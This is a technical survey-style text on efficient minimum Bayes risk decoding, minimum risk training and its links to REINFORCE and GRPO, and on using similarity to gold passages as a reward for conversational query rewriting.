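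A single average can be a poor summary when the pseudo-references fall into several groups. In *Centroid-Based Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Deguchi, Sakai and colleagues (2024) sort the pseudo-reference embeddings into 64 clusters and score each candidate against the centre of each cluster. With 1,024 samples, this made the pairwise step, including clustering, 5.7 times faster and lowered the average COMET score from 82.2 to 82.1. The whole process after generation became only 1.8 times faster, because encoding took as long as before.

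When the candidates came from nine different translation models, the clustered version scored 87.0, against 86.7 for standard MBR decoding. The clustered version gives every cluster the same weight, however many samples it contains, so it estimates a different average, in which a large group of similar translations has less influence. These tests used COMET both to choose and to score the translations, so the improvement needs confirming with another metric.

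Speed-ups from different papers are hard to compare. Both papers used the same version of COMET with 1,024 samples, yet standard comparison took 23.1 seconds per sentence in one and 0.6 seconds in the other. Differences in code and hardware can evidently matter more than the choice of approximation.

Another way to save calls is to stop scoring weak candidates early. *Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Confidence-based Pruning* (Cheng and Vlachos, 2023) introduces a method that first scores every candidate against eight pseudo-references. It then draws 500 random resamples of those pseudo-references, with replacement, and counts how often each candidate does at least as well as the current leader. It drops any candidate that does so in 1% of the resamples or fewer. The method then doubles the number of pseudo-references and repeats these steps until one candidate remains or it has used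 256 pseudo-references. The resampling reuses existing scores, so it adds no utility calls.

On German–English translation, pruning cut the number of COMET calls per sentence from 65,082 to 3,831, and the average COMET score stayed at 78.37. Pruned and standard MBR decoding chose the same translation 85% of the time. When they differed, bilingual readers preferred the standard choice in 48 cases and the pruned choice in 42, and called 35 a tie.

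Pruning cut the number of utility calls by a factor of 17, but the time for 100 sentences only fell from 398 to 211 seconds, compared with 27 seconds for beam search. Pairwise scoring fell from 193 to 13 seconds, while generation still took 96 seconds and encoding about 100. The saving should be larger with a cross-encoder such as BLEURT, where the calls take most of the time, but Cheng and Vlachos did not test one.

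Their method also needs a threshold and a schedule for adding pseudo-references. *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) avoids such settings by treating the problem as a search for the medoid, for which a fast approximate algorithm already existed.

### Filling in the score table

Trabelsi, Vilar and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms*, score a random selection of pairs and estimate the rest, much as a film service predicts ratings from the ones it has. They call this probabilistic MBR decoding. It gives each candidate $i$ a short vector $x_i$ and each pseudo-reference $j$ a short vector $y_j$, and it uses their dot product as the estimated score. To find the vectors, it minimises

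$$\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{scored}} (u_{ij} - x_i \cdot y_j)^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^2 + \sum_j \lVert y_j\rVert^2\right)$$

where $u_{ij}$ is a score that the metric has computed. The second term keeps the vectors small, so that they do not fit a few scores too closely. The algorithm holds one set of vectors fixed while it solves for the other, then swaps them and repeats.

This works well if a few patterns account for most of the table. Singular values measure the size of each independent pattern. In 64 by 64 tables of scores from MetricX, another learned metric, the largest singular value averaged 46.7 and the second largest 2.1. Trabelsi and colleagues conclude that one pattern captures most of the information. However, a table with 0.73 in every cell would also have a largest singular value of 46.7, with the rest zero. The result may mainly reflect that the scores are similar,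 while the choice of output depends on the small differences between them.

The translation results are better evidence. With 128 candidates and one sixteenth of the scores, English–German translations scored 83.63 on COMET, against 83.52 with the full table. But fully comparing a random 32 of the candidates takes the same number of calls and also gave 83.52, and generating only 32 would reduce generation compute too. Professional translators found a clearer difference in a test with 256 candidates. On 65 examples where all the methods chose different translations, the error score was 1.17 with the full table, 1.37 with completion and 1.57 with a smaller set of candidates. The paper's figures for English–Russian are identical to those for English–German in every cell, which looks like a copying error.

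Completion works poorly when too few of the table's scores are known. Natsumi, Deguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement-Constrained Probabilistic Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested it on 1,024 candidates with BLEURT as the utility. Computing one sixteenth of the scores lowered the English–German BLEURT score only from 57.4 to 57.2, but computing one in 512 lowered it to 50.4. Choosing the most probable translation scored 45.3. With one in 512, the method has an average of two known scores per candidate and must use them to estimate eight numbers for every candidate and eight for every pseudo-reference.

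Their remedy is to spend part of the budget on a distilled metric, a smaller network trained to imitate BLEURT. BLEURT scores one pair in 1,024, and the distilled metric scores between one in 256 and one in 64, depending on its size. The method fits a table for each metric at the same time and adds a penalty when their vectors differ:

$$\gamma\left(\sum_i \lVert x_i - x'_i\rVert^2 + \sum_j \lVert y_j - y'_j\rVert^2\right)$$

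The primed vectors belong to the distilled metric, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty's strength. The denser table can then guide the sparser one.

The penalty cut the squared error of the completed English–German table from 26.1 to 10.3 with the smallest distilled metric, using about as much compute as ordinary completion with one pair in 512 scored. The largest distilled metric gave the best translations, with a BLEURT score of 51.8. This keeps 54% of the gain from full MBR decoding, compared with 42% without the penalty. With a larger compute budget, comparable to scoring one pair in 16, the penalty made almost no difference. The method therefore helps mainly when the budget is so small that much of the gain from MBR decoding is lost.

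### When a formula gives the best answer

All the methods so far choose among the candidates. The formulas mentioned earlier for answers with a simple structure avoid the pairwise comparisons, so their cost grows only in proportion to the number of samples. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* derives them for several structures:

| Structure | Loss | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
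| One label | 0 if the labels match, 1 otherwise | The most frequent label |
| Set of items | Number of items that are in only one of the two sets | Every item that is in at least half of the samples |
| Graph of relations | Number of relations that are in only one of the two graphs | Every relation that is in at least half of the samples |
| Unit embedding | One minus the cosine | The mean vector, scaled to length one |
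| Probability distribution | Kullback–Leibler divergence | The mean distribution |

The rule for sets works because the loss is a sum over items, so the method can include or exclude each item separately. Suppose a model answers three times which oceans border the United States, with {Pacific, Atlantic}, {Atlantic, Arctic} and {Pacific, Arctic}. Each ocean is in two of the three samples, so the best answer contains all three oceans, although no sample does. It differs from each sample by one item, so its expected loss is 1. Each of the samples has an expected loss of 4/3.

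In the paper's tests with 20 samples per question, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, had an average loss of 0.73 on questions with several correct answers, compared with 0.84 from choosing the best sample. Part of this gain may come from leaving out doubtful items. For instance, if every sample names a different ocean, the best answer under this loss is the empty set.

For translation, the formula gives a vector, but the user needs a text, so the paper's method returns the sample closest to that vector. MBR decoding with cosine similarity would choose the same sample, by the mean-vector identity, so the COMET score did not improve. For single labels, the formula is majority voting.

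The saving in computing time is also limited. 20 samples give only 400 pairs to compare, and the model still has to generate the samples. Converting each reply into a set or graph and converting the result back into text may both require another language model.

### The cost of producing training data

MBR decoding can also supply training data, so that the trained model can later use a search that needs less compute. Candidates must then be compared for every training example. Finkelstein and colleagues generated 256 candidates for each English sentence and chose the best German translation with BLEURT or a quality-estimation version of MetricX. They ran the scoring on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks.

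| Data | MBR scoring with BLEURT | Quality-estimation scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 30,426 sentences from translation test sets | 7.8 hours on 500 TPUv4 chips | 1.1 hours on 32 TPUv3 chips |
| 200,000 sentences from the web | 5.1 hours on 5,000 TPUv4 chips | 7.3 hours on 32 TPUv3 chips |

The larger MBR dataset took 25,500 chip-hours, or almost three years on a single chip. Each sentence took about 7.65 minutes, compared with 4.2 seconds for quality estimation, even though quality estimation ran on slower chips. These times cover only the scoring, which Finkelstein and colleagues identify as the bottleneck. Trabelsi and colleagues' estimates support this. For each language pair, they estimate about 2,500 chip-hours to generate the samples and 48,000 to score pairs of samples, though on different generations of chip.

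A developer must repeat this computation for each new set of MBR outputs, for example after improving the model. Matrix completion could reduce it, but reference aggregation would not help, because BLEURT is a cross-encoder. Scoring one pair in 16 would cut the 25,500 chip-hours to about 1,600, and Natsumi and colleagues found little loss of quality with BLEURT at that rate. Using 32 candidates instead of 256 would reduce the computation even more, because it cuts the number of pairs by a factor of 64. Finkelstein and colleagues found that training data chosen from 32 candidates worked as well as data chosen from 256, but they tested this only with quality estimation.

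## Training a model to minimise expected risk

### The loss

Minimum risk training compares each candidate only with a known correct text, so scoring $k$ candidates takes $k$ utility calls instead of $k^2$. Most of the extra computing time goes into generating new candidates as the model changes.

For an input $x$ with the correct text $r$, the risk is the expected loss of the model's outputs:

$$\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, \Delta(y, r)$$

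Here $\Delta(y, r)$ is the loss of the output $y$ when $r$ is the reference, for example minus its BLEU score. Training lowers the sum of these risks over all the training examples. Shen and colleagues approximate the risk with a small set $S$ of candidates, whose probabilities they rescale to add up to one:

$$q_j = \frac{p(y_j \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{i \in S} p(y_i \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

The loss for one example is then $\sum_{j} q_j\, \Delta(y_j, r)$. Each update has four steps:

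1. Sample 100 translations from the current model, add the correct translation and remove duplicates.
2. Compute the loss of each translation against the correct one.
3. Compute the $q_j$ and the weighted loss.
4. Change the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the weighted loss.

The exponent $\alpha$, the sharpness parameter, is needed because the probabilities of whole sentences differ enormously. Suppose two candidates have log-probabilities of −10 and −30. With $\alpha = 1$, the first has about 485 million times the weight of the second, so the second has almost no influence. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the ratio is 7.4, and with $\alpha = 0.005$ it is 1.1. On Chinese–English translation, Shen and colleagues found that 0.1 lowered BLEU dramatically and 0.005 raised it consistently, while 0.0001 gave lower scores than 0.005. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine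 Translation* (2016) also adopted 0.005, with 20 samples.

*Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) dealt with the same problem by dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens. For a 25-token sentence, this has the same effect as setting $\alpha$ to 0.04.

### The gradient

Let $R_j = -\Delta(y_j, r)$ be the reward of candidate $j$ and $s_j = \log p(y_j \mid x)$ its log-probability. Lowering the loss means raising the weighted mean reward $\bar{R} = \sum_i q_i R_i$. Raising $s_j$ increases $q_j$ and decreases every other $q_i$:

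$$\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial s_j} = \alpha\, q_i \left(\mathbb{1}[i=j] - q_j\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[i=j]$ is 1 when $i$ and $j$ are the same candidate and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $R_i$ and summing over $i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \bar{R}}{\partial s_j} = \alpha\, q_j \left(R_j - \bar{R}\right)$$

This is the push on candidate $j$. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, then turns the pushes into changes to the model's weights. The utility enters only as a number, so it does not need to be differentiable and can be a word-counting score such as BLEU or a neural network.

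Shen and colleagues illustrate the loss with three candidate translations. The table shows one of their cases, with the losses turned into rewards and the pushes added. The weighted mean reward is 0.61.

| Candidate | Reward | Probability $q_j$ | Reward minus mean | Push, divided by $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | +0.39 | +0.117 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.31 | −0.062 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.11 | −0.055 |

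Candidate 3 is better than candidate 2, but training pushes it down almost as hard because it is more probable. Without candidate 1, the mean would be 0.44 and training would push candidate 3 up. The direction of the push depends on the other candidates in the set, so training can push down an excellent output when the others are slightly better. If three equally probable candidates have similarities of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 to the reference, training pushes the first down slightly.

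### Why the total probability can drift

The three pushes in the table add up to zero because weighted deviations from a weighted mean always cancel. The loss depends on the candidates' probabilities only through their ratios, so if every candidate became a thousand times less probable, each $q_j$ and the loss would stay the same.

The total probability of the candidates can therefore fall without affecting the loss. A neural network uses the same weights for all texts, so an update that makes a bad translation less probable can also make a good translation with similar wording less probable. The loss still decreases if the bad translation's probability falls by a larger proportion.

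Edunov and colleagues describe a failure of this kind. When they added the correct translation to the candidates, training could become unstable because the model learned to "assign low probabilities nearly everywhere" while still scoring the correct translation slightly higher. This ruined the candidates it generated next. The loss favours the correct translation because it has the highest reward in the set, and the model can reduce the loss by making all its own outputs less probable. Edunov and colleagues left the correct translation out of their main experiments and gave no figures for the failure. Shen and colleagues included it and reported no such problem. The two set-ups differ in the number of candidates and the treatment of sentence length, among other things, and neither group tested which difference matters.

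Generating fresh candidates limits the drift. When the listed candidates lose probability, other texts gain it, and those texts then appear in later samples and receive their own rewards. A fixed list does not correct the drift in this way. In Edunov and colleagues' German–English experiments, fresh candidates gave a BLEU score of 32.85, against 32.44 for candidates generated once before training, but the fixed list was 26 times faster. They attribute its lower score to stale candidates, which the model may learn to tell apart after a single update. Drift could also have contributed, but they did not measure it.

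Another safeguard is to mix in the ordinary training loss, which is minus the log-probability of the correct text. That loss depends on the probability itself rather than a ratio, so it rises if the model makes the correct text less probable. Edunov and colleagues' model scored 32.85 with a weight of 0.3 on the ordinary loss and 0.7 on the risk, compared with 32.45 for the risk alone and 32.21 for the ordinary loss alone.

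### How it relates to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards for its own outputs. Its most direct form for text raises the expected reward $\sum_y p(y \mid x) R(y)$ under the model's actual probabilities, without rescaling them over a set. Because the gradient of $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[ R(y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x) \right]$$

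REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient method, estimates this average from samples, often one per input. The estimate is correct on average but noisy. For example, if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled text, including the bad ones, and these pushes only balance out over many samples.

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward reduces the noise. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, show why this leaves the average gradient unchanged, provided that $b$ does not depend on the sampled text:

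$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[ b\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x) \right] = b\, \nabla \sum_y p(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

In minimum risk training, the weighted mean $\bar{R}$ is the baseline. Earlier REINFORCE systems trained an extra component to predict the baseline, whereas self-critical training uses the reward of the model's own greedy output. A sampled caption becomes more probable only if it scores higher than the greedy caption. In one comparison, self-critical training reached 106.3 on CIDEr, a word-overlap score for captions, compared with 104.9 for an earlier method with a learned baseline and 90.9 for ordinary training. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020) reduced the noise further with a different baseline.

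Current reinforcement learning for language models often takes the baseline from a group of samples. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced one such method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question many times, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. GRPO also divides the difference between each reward and this baseline by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out this division.

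| Method | Weight of each candidate | Subtracted from its reward | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum risk training | $q_j$ | Weighted mean of the set | – |
| REINFORCE | Equal | Nothing, or a baseline | – |
| Self-critical training | Equal | Reward of the greedy output | – |
| GRPO | Equal | Mean of the group | Standard deviation of the group |
| Dr. GRPO | Equal | Mean of the group | – |

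As $\alpha$ approaches zero in minimum risk training, the weights $q_j$ become equal and the push on each candidate becomes proportional to its reward minus the plain average, as in Dr. GRPO. At Shen and colleagues' setting of 0.005, the weights are already nearly equal. The candidate sets still differ, because Shen and colleagues remove duplicates, so a frequent output counts only once, and add the correct text. Unlike Shen and colleagues' loss, GRPO also usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model and a limit on the size of each update, both of which restrain drift.

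GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between similarity rewards. Similarities of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22 after normalisation, and so do 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A difference of 0.01, which may be noise in the embeddings, then has the same weight in the training update as a difference of 0.2. Minimum risk training and Dr. GRPO keep the original scale.

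Most published evidence on dividing by the standard deviation comes from tasks with right or wrong answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, points out that the division gives some questions more weight than others. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a group split seven to one has a small standard deviation, so almost settled questions get the largest adjustments. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found, in a study of an arithmetic puzzle, that responses grew longer and the reward stalled with the division but not without it. Training with only the negative adjustments reproduced the problem, while training with only the positive ones did not.

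Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that subtracting the group mean is the same as comparing each sample with the average of the others, apart from a constant factor. Only the division changes what the model learns to maximise. They also calculate how often the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, since the model learns nothing from such a group. On a large set of mathematics problems, this happened in 44% of groups of eight. A graded reward such as a cosine rarely gives identical scores, so it largely avoids this problem.

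*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identifies a second bias, from dividing the loss by response length. A long wrong answer is then penalised less per token than a short one, and a long correct answer is rewarded less, so training favours longer wrong answers and shorter correct ones. Edunov and colleagues divide log-probabilities by length, which scales the gradient per token in the same way.

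### Results in translation

Shen and colleagues applied minimum risk training to models that had already gone through ordinary training. On Chinese–English translation, it raised BLEU by up to 7.2 points, from 33.7 to 40.9 on one test set. The gains were smaller for English–French (29.9 to 31.3) and English–German (16.5 to 18.0). Shen and colleagues suggest this is because the Chinese–English data had four reference translations per sentence instead of one, and because Chinese and English are less closely related than the other pairs. Two evaluators compared 100 Chinese–English translations without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred minimum risk training in about 54% of cases and ordinary training in about 23%.

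TER is an error rate based on the number of edits needed to correct a translation, so lower is better. Surprisingly, training on BLEU gave a lower TER (53.5) than training on TER itself (53.8). Shen and colleagues suggest that this may be because the training losses score single sentences, while the final metrics score a whole test set at once.

The training curve for minimum risk training shows little sign of instability. BLEU rose steeply for about 30 hours and then gradually, with "slight oscillations". Under ordinary training, BLEU peaked after about 20 hours and then dropped sharply. On the same 20 graphics cards, minimum risk training processed 13,000 batches an hour, compared with 20,000 for ordinary training.

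Later gains over stronger models were smaller. Edunov and colleagues gained about 0.6 points on German–English and 0.4 on a much larger English–French dataset, or 0.2 with an improved model. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, applied REINFORCE to Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They call reinforcement learning "highly unstable and inefficient", but report average scores and no failed runs. REINFORCE alone raised Chinese–English BLEU from 24.3 to 24.7, and mixing in the ordinary loss raised it to 25.0. The best weight for the ordinary loss was again 0.3. A learned baseline made no difference, and their explanation is that the model's outputs are so concentrated that a single sample represents them well.

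Wu and colleagues got better results when they generated candidates by sampling rather than beam search, while Edunov and colleagues found the opposite. The difference in losses may explain this. REINFORCE relies on outputs appearing in proportion to their probability, and beam search breaks that condition. Minimum risk training computes each candidate's weight explicitly, so it can use a list from beam search.

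The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) concludes that reinforcement learning rarely improves much on strong translation models. It cites a large system whose gains in BLEU did not show up in human evaluation. Minimum risk training remains in use for specialised tasks. *Enhancing Small Language Models for Power Outage Report Generation* (2026) adopts it because the quality of a structured report depends on the whole text rather than on individual tokens.

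### Whether the reward explains the gains

The most sceptical study is by Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They prove that the rescaled loss of Shen and colleagues does not maximise the expected reward. In their counterexample, a model with one adjustable number $\theta$ has three possible outputs:

| Output | Probability | Reward |
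|---|---|---|
| a | $\theta$ | 1 |
| b | $2\theta^2$ | 0 |
| c | $1 - \theta - 2\theta^2$ | 0.5 |

The expected reward is highest at $\theta = 0.25$, but training with two samples per update converges to $\theta \approx 0.295$. This lowers the expected reward only slightly, from 0.5625 to 0.5605. Choshen and colleagues add that defining $\theta$ differently can make it land arbitrarily far from its best value. This would change the distance between the two parameter values but not the loss of reward.

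The best-known experiment by Choshen and colleagues used REINFORCE to train a German–English model. Its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with a BLEU-based reward, and to 30.72 with a constant reward of 1, which contains no information about quality. They suggest that the gain came partly from peakiness, an effect in which REINFORCE mostly samples tokens that are already probable and makes them more probable, whatever the reward.

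This result does not apply to minimum risk training. With a constant reward, every $R_j$ equals $\bar{R}$, so the gradient is zero and the model does not change. In Choshen and colleagues' simulations, minimum risk training increased peakiness only slightly.

A more relevant weakness is that training cannot reward an output the model never samples. Choshen and colleagues simulated minimum risk training on the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of about 30,000, with 20 samples per update. After 50,000 updates, the correct token had become the most probable if it started in second place, but training had difficulty promoting it if it started third or lower. In a real translation model, when the top choice was wrong, the correct token ranked fourth or lower about half the time. The simulation may be too pessimistic because it treats each choice separately, whereas in a real model an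 improvement on one sentence can carry over to others. Adding the correct text to the candidates would also help, but Edunov and colleagues found that this could destabilise training.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the constant-reward test in two settings. In one, the model continued training on data it had already learned from. In the other, it had to adapt from general text to transcripts of talks. The table gives BLEU scores with a beam size of five.

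| Training | Same data | New kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward minus average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Ordinary training on correct translations | – | 29.38 |

When the model had little left to learn, all the methods improved it so little that a constant reward did almost as well as a real one. On the new kind of text, the real reward added between 2 and 7 points. The constant reward added nothing, even though it more than doubled the average probability of the top token, so peakiness alone does not explain the gains. Minimum risk training did best of the reward-based methods, but it used five samples per sentence while REINFORCE used one, so the comparison does not show how much of its advantage comes from the loss.

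### Training on semantic similarity

Most of this work used BLEU as the reward. In *Beyond BLEU*, Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) replaced it with the cosine between sentence embeddings. Their encoder averages a sentence's token embeddings, and they trained it on 16.8 million paraphrase pairs.

The cosine alone did not work well. Nothing stopped the model from producing long sentences, often with repeated words. They therefore multiplied it by a length penalty:

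$$\text{reward} = \cos(r, h) \times \left( e^{\,1 - \frac{\max(|r|, |h|)}{\min(|r|, |h|)}} \right)^{0.25}$$

Here $r$ is the reference, $h$ is the candidate, and $|r|$ and $|h|$ are their lengths. A candidate loses 22% of its reward if it is either twice or half as long as the reference.

The rest of the design follows Edunov and colleagues. Beam search generates eight candidates, the set excludes the correct translation, and the ordinary loss has a weight of 0.2 to 0.4. Wieting and colleagues trained models to translate four languages into English, using 208,000 to 284,000 sentence pairs for each language. Translators then rated 200 outputs per language on a scale from 0 to 5.

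| Source language | BLEU: ordinary training | BLEU: BLEU reward | BLEU: similarity reward | Rating: ordinary training | Rating: BLEU reward | Rating: similarity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 27.52 | 27.92 | 28.56 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Czech | 17.02 | 17.38 | 17.60 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Russian | 17.92 | 17.97 | 18.44 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Turkish | 14.47 | 15.10 | 15.47 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

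The similarity reward gave the highest BLEU score for all four languages, even though the other reward was BLEU itself. But in the human ratings, it was significantly better than ordinary training only for Russian, and for Turkish it was significantly worse than both alternatives because the outputs repeated themselves. Wieting and colleagues suggest that the reward may need a model that already translates reasonably well. All the systems were weak. On the human rating scale, a 1 means that the topic is right but the meaning is different.

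Training also converged faster with the similarity reward. After one pass through the German–English data, the model with this reward had a BLEU score of 28.10 on the validation set, compared with 27.63 for the model with the BLEU reward. Its expected loss also fell faster over the first ten passes, whether measured with BLEU or with similarity.

They attribute this to partial credit and more varied scores. BLEU gives no credit for a synonym and gives many different candidates the same score. Wieting and colleagues compared the eight candidates for each sentence in pairs, and the two candidates' scores differed in 99.0% of pairs with the similarity reward and 85.1% with BLEU. Candidates with equal rewards have the same $R_j - \bar{R}$ in the gradient formula, so the reward provides no basis for favouring one over the other in training.

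These results count against the view that similarity rewards are inherently unstable. Wieting and colleagues also write that their metric "stabilizes training" more than BLEU does, but their evidence is about how quickly training converged, and they did not report how much results varied between repeated runs. Their set-up included safeguards such as the length penalty, the ordinary loss and a fixed size for each gradient, yet the Turkish model still produced repetitive output. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) describes a more serious failure with a learned metric, discussed later. The reference in these experiments was also a translation of the same sentence and about as long as a good output, whereas a search query is usually much shorter than the passage it should retrieve.

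## Similarity to a gold passage as a training signal for search queries

### Rewriting questions that depend on a conversation

Search engines need queries that make sense on their own, but a question asked mid-conversation often relies on what came before. In one example, a user asks about journalist John Stossel's most popular publications, and the answer names the book *Give Me a Break*. The user then asks, "What was the response?" A search for those words alone is unlikely to find a passage about the book. Conversational query reformulation adds the missing information from the earlier turns.

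The obvious approach is to train a model to imitate rewrites written by people. T5QR, a common baseline, does this with the 220-million-parameter model T5-base. *CONQRR* (Wu, Luan and colleagues, 2021) compares such rewrites with those of the system of the same name, which learns from search results. The table shows three rewrites of the Stossel question and, for each, the rank at which a search returned the gold passage, which is the passage marked correct in the dataset.

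| Rewriter | Rewritten question | Rank of the gold passage |
|---|---|---|
| Person | "What was the response to", followed by the book's long full title | Below 100 |
| T5QR | "What was the response to the book Give Me a Break?" | Below 100 |
| CONQRR | "What was the response to John Stossel's book, Give Me a Break?" | 2 |

The human rewrite is clear to a reader, but it leaves out the author's name, which is prominent in the gold passage. People who write these rewrites are usually told to make the question clear to someone who has not seen the conversation, rather than to help a search engine. Wu, Luan and colleagues examined 50 questions for which the gold passage ranked higher with CONQRR's rewrite than with the human one. In 70% of them, CONQRR's rewrite contained additional, correct context.

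Experiments on this task use two kinds of search. Keyword search, here always with the BM25 formula, scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Dense search compares the query's embedding with each passage's embedding. The main measure is mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of one divided by the rank of the gold passage. The figures here are multiplied by 100, so a system that always ranked the gold passage second would score 50.

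On QReCC, a dataset of about 14,000 conversations with 54 million passages to search, Wu, Luan and colleagues used the whole conversation as a keyword query, without rewriting it. This scored 62.0 when the gold passage came from a document already used in the conversation, compared with 44.0 for human rewrites. When the passage came from a new document, it scored only 15.4, compared with 31.8 for human rewrites. A good rewriter therefore has to add context while the topic stays the same and drop it when the topic changes.

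### CONQRR and a reward from search results

CONQRR starts from T5QR and continues with self-critical training, which compares each sampled rewrite with the greedy one. A rewrite scores 1 if the search engine ranks the target passage first and 0 otherwise. Searching 54 million passages at every training step would take too long, so the engine ranks only a small pool containing the target passage and one other passage for each question in the batch.

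For each training question, a keyword search with the human rewrite returns 100 passages. The target is the passage whose text overlaps most with the recorded answer, not an annotated gold passage.

On QReCC, this training raised the keyword score from 32.8 to 38.3 and the dense score from 36.1 to 41.8. Human rewrites scored 39.8 and 42.2. With dense search, CONQRR also beat T5QR when it started from a model that had not been trained on human rewrites.

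The gains did not carry over to every kind of conversation. On a part of the test set whose source was absent from the training data, the keyword score fell from 23.0 to 19.8. Giving the ordinary loss on human rewrites a weight of 0.01 brought it back to 22.9. Rewrites also became much longer when the reward came from dense search, averaging 28 tokens on the largest part of the test set, compared with 12 for human rewrites.

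When rewrites are scored 0 or 1, the sampled and greedy rewrites can get the same score, and the model then learns nothing. A graded reward, such as the cosine similarity between a rewrite and the gold passage, largely avoids these ties.

### How IterCQR trains on similarity

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *IterCQR*, published at a conference in 2024, used this cosine as the reward and needed no human rewrites. Their method trains T5-base in rounds:

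1. Have GPT-3.5 rewrite every training question, using the three preceding turns as context. Train the model to imitate these rewrites.
2. Generate ten candidates for each question with beam search. The maximum query length is 32 tokens.
3. Embed each candidate with ANCE, a dense search model trained on ordinary search queries, and compute its cosine with the gold passage. ANCE's weights stay frozen, so each passage needs embedding only once.
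4. Rescale the cosines to run from 0 to 1.
5. Apply minimum risk training to the ten candidates, going through the data twice.
6. Generate ten new candidates with the updated model, select the one with the highest cosine and train the model to reproduce it. Repeat this step in every later round.

The QReCC model went through five rounds of training, and the model for TopiOCQA, the other main dataset, went through 15. Only the first round for each model used minimum risk training. Jang and colleagues then switched to training on the single best candidate because they found further rounds of minimum risk training unstable.

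The loss in step 5 is the one from Shen and colleagues with a rescaled cosine as the reward:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{10} q_j \tilde{R}_j, \qquad \tilde{R}_j = \frac{\cos(c_j, p) - m}{M - m}$$

Here $c_j$ is the embedding of candidate $j$, $p$ is that of the gold passage, and $q_j$ is the candidate's share of the ten candidates' total probability. The smallest and largest cosines are $m$ and $M$. Jang and colleagues added the rescaling because most cosines fell within a narrow range, which could make the training signal too coarse.

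Rescaling divides every push in the gradient by $M - m$. Suppose three equally probable candidates have cosines of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97. If $m$ and $M$ come from these candidates, the rewards become 0, 0.5 and 1, and the push on each candidate is 50 times as strong as without rescaling. Small differences then count as much as large ones, as with GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If $m$ and $M$ come from the whole training set, all questions get the same multiplier, and small differences stay small relative to large ones. The paper does not specify which version it used.

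In one of the paper's examples, a user reads an answer describing the flag of Ecuador and asks whether it resembles any other flag. GPT-3.5 wrote the query "Does the flag of Ecuador resemble any other flag?" The trained model's query also mentions the flag's yellow, blue and red bands, taken from the earlier answer. The gold passage opens with the same description, so including it makes the query more similar to the passage.

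Over the rounds, queries generally became longer and shared more words with both the conversation and the gold passage. The change was sharpest in the round of minimum risk training.

### Results and transfer

TopiOCQA contains 3,920 conversations with about 13 questions each. Its frequent changes of topic make it harder than QReCC. The table gives MRR for Jang and colleagues' model and several alternatives. ConvGQR combines a rewrite with a predicted answer and learns from human rewrites.

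| Rewriter | TopiOCQA, dense | TopiOCQA, keyword | QReCC, dense | QReCC, keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original question) | 4.1 | 2.1 | 10.2 | 6.5 |
| T5-base after step 1 | 17.8 | 13.2 | 35.8 | 32.2 |
| T5QR | 23.0 | 11.3 | 34.5 | 33.4 |
| ConvGQR | 25.6 | 12.4 | 42.0 | 44.1 |
| IterCQR | 26.3 | 16.5 | 42.9 | 46.7 |
| Human rewrites | – | – | 38.4 | 39.7 |

Training on similarity clearly improved the starting model, by 3.3 to 14.5 points. The trained model also beat human rewrites on QReCC. Its advantage over ConvGQR in dense search was less than one point on each dataset and could be due to chance, because Jang and colleagues trained their model only once. The advantages were larger in keyword search, even though the reward came from a dense model. Copying useful words from the conversation evidently helps both kinds of search.

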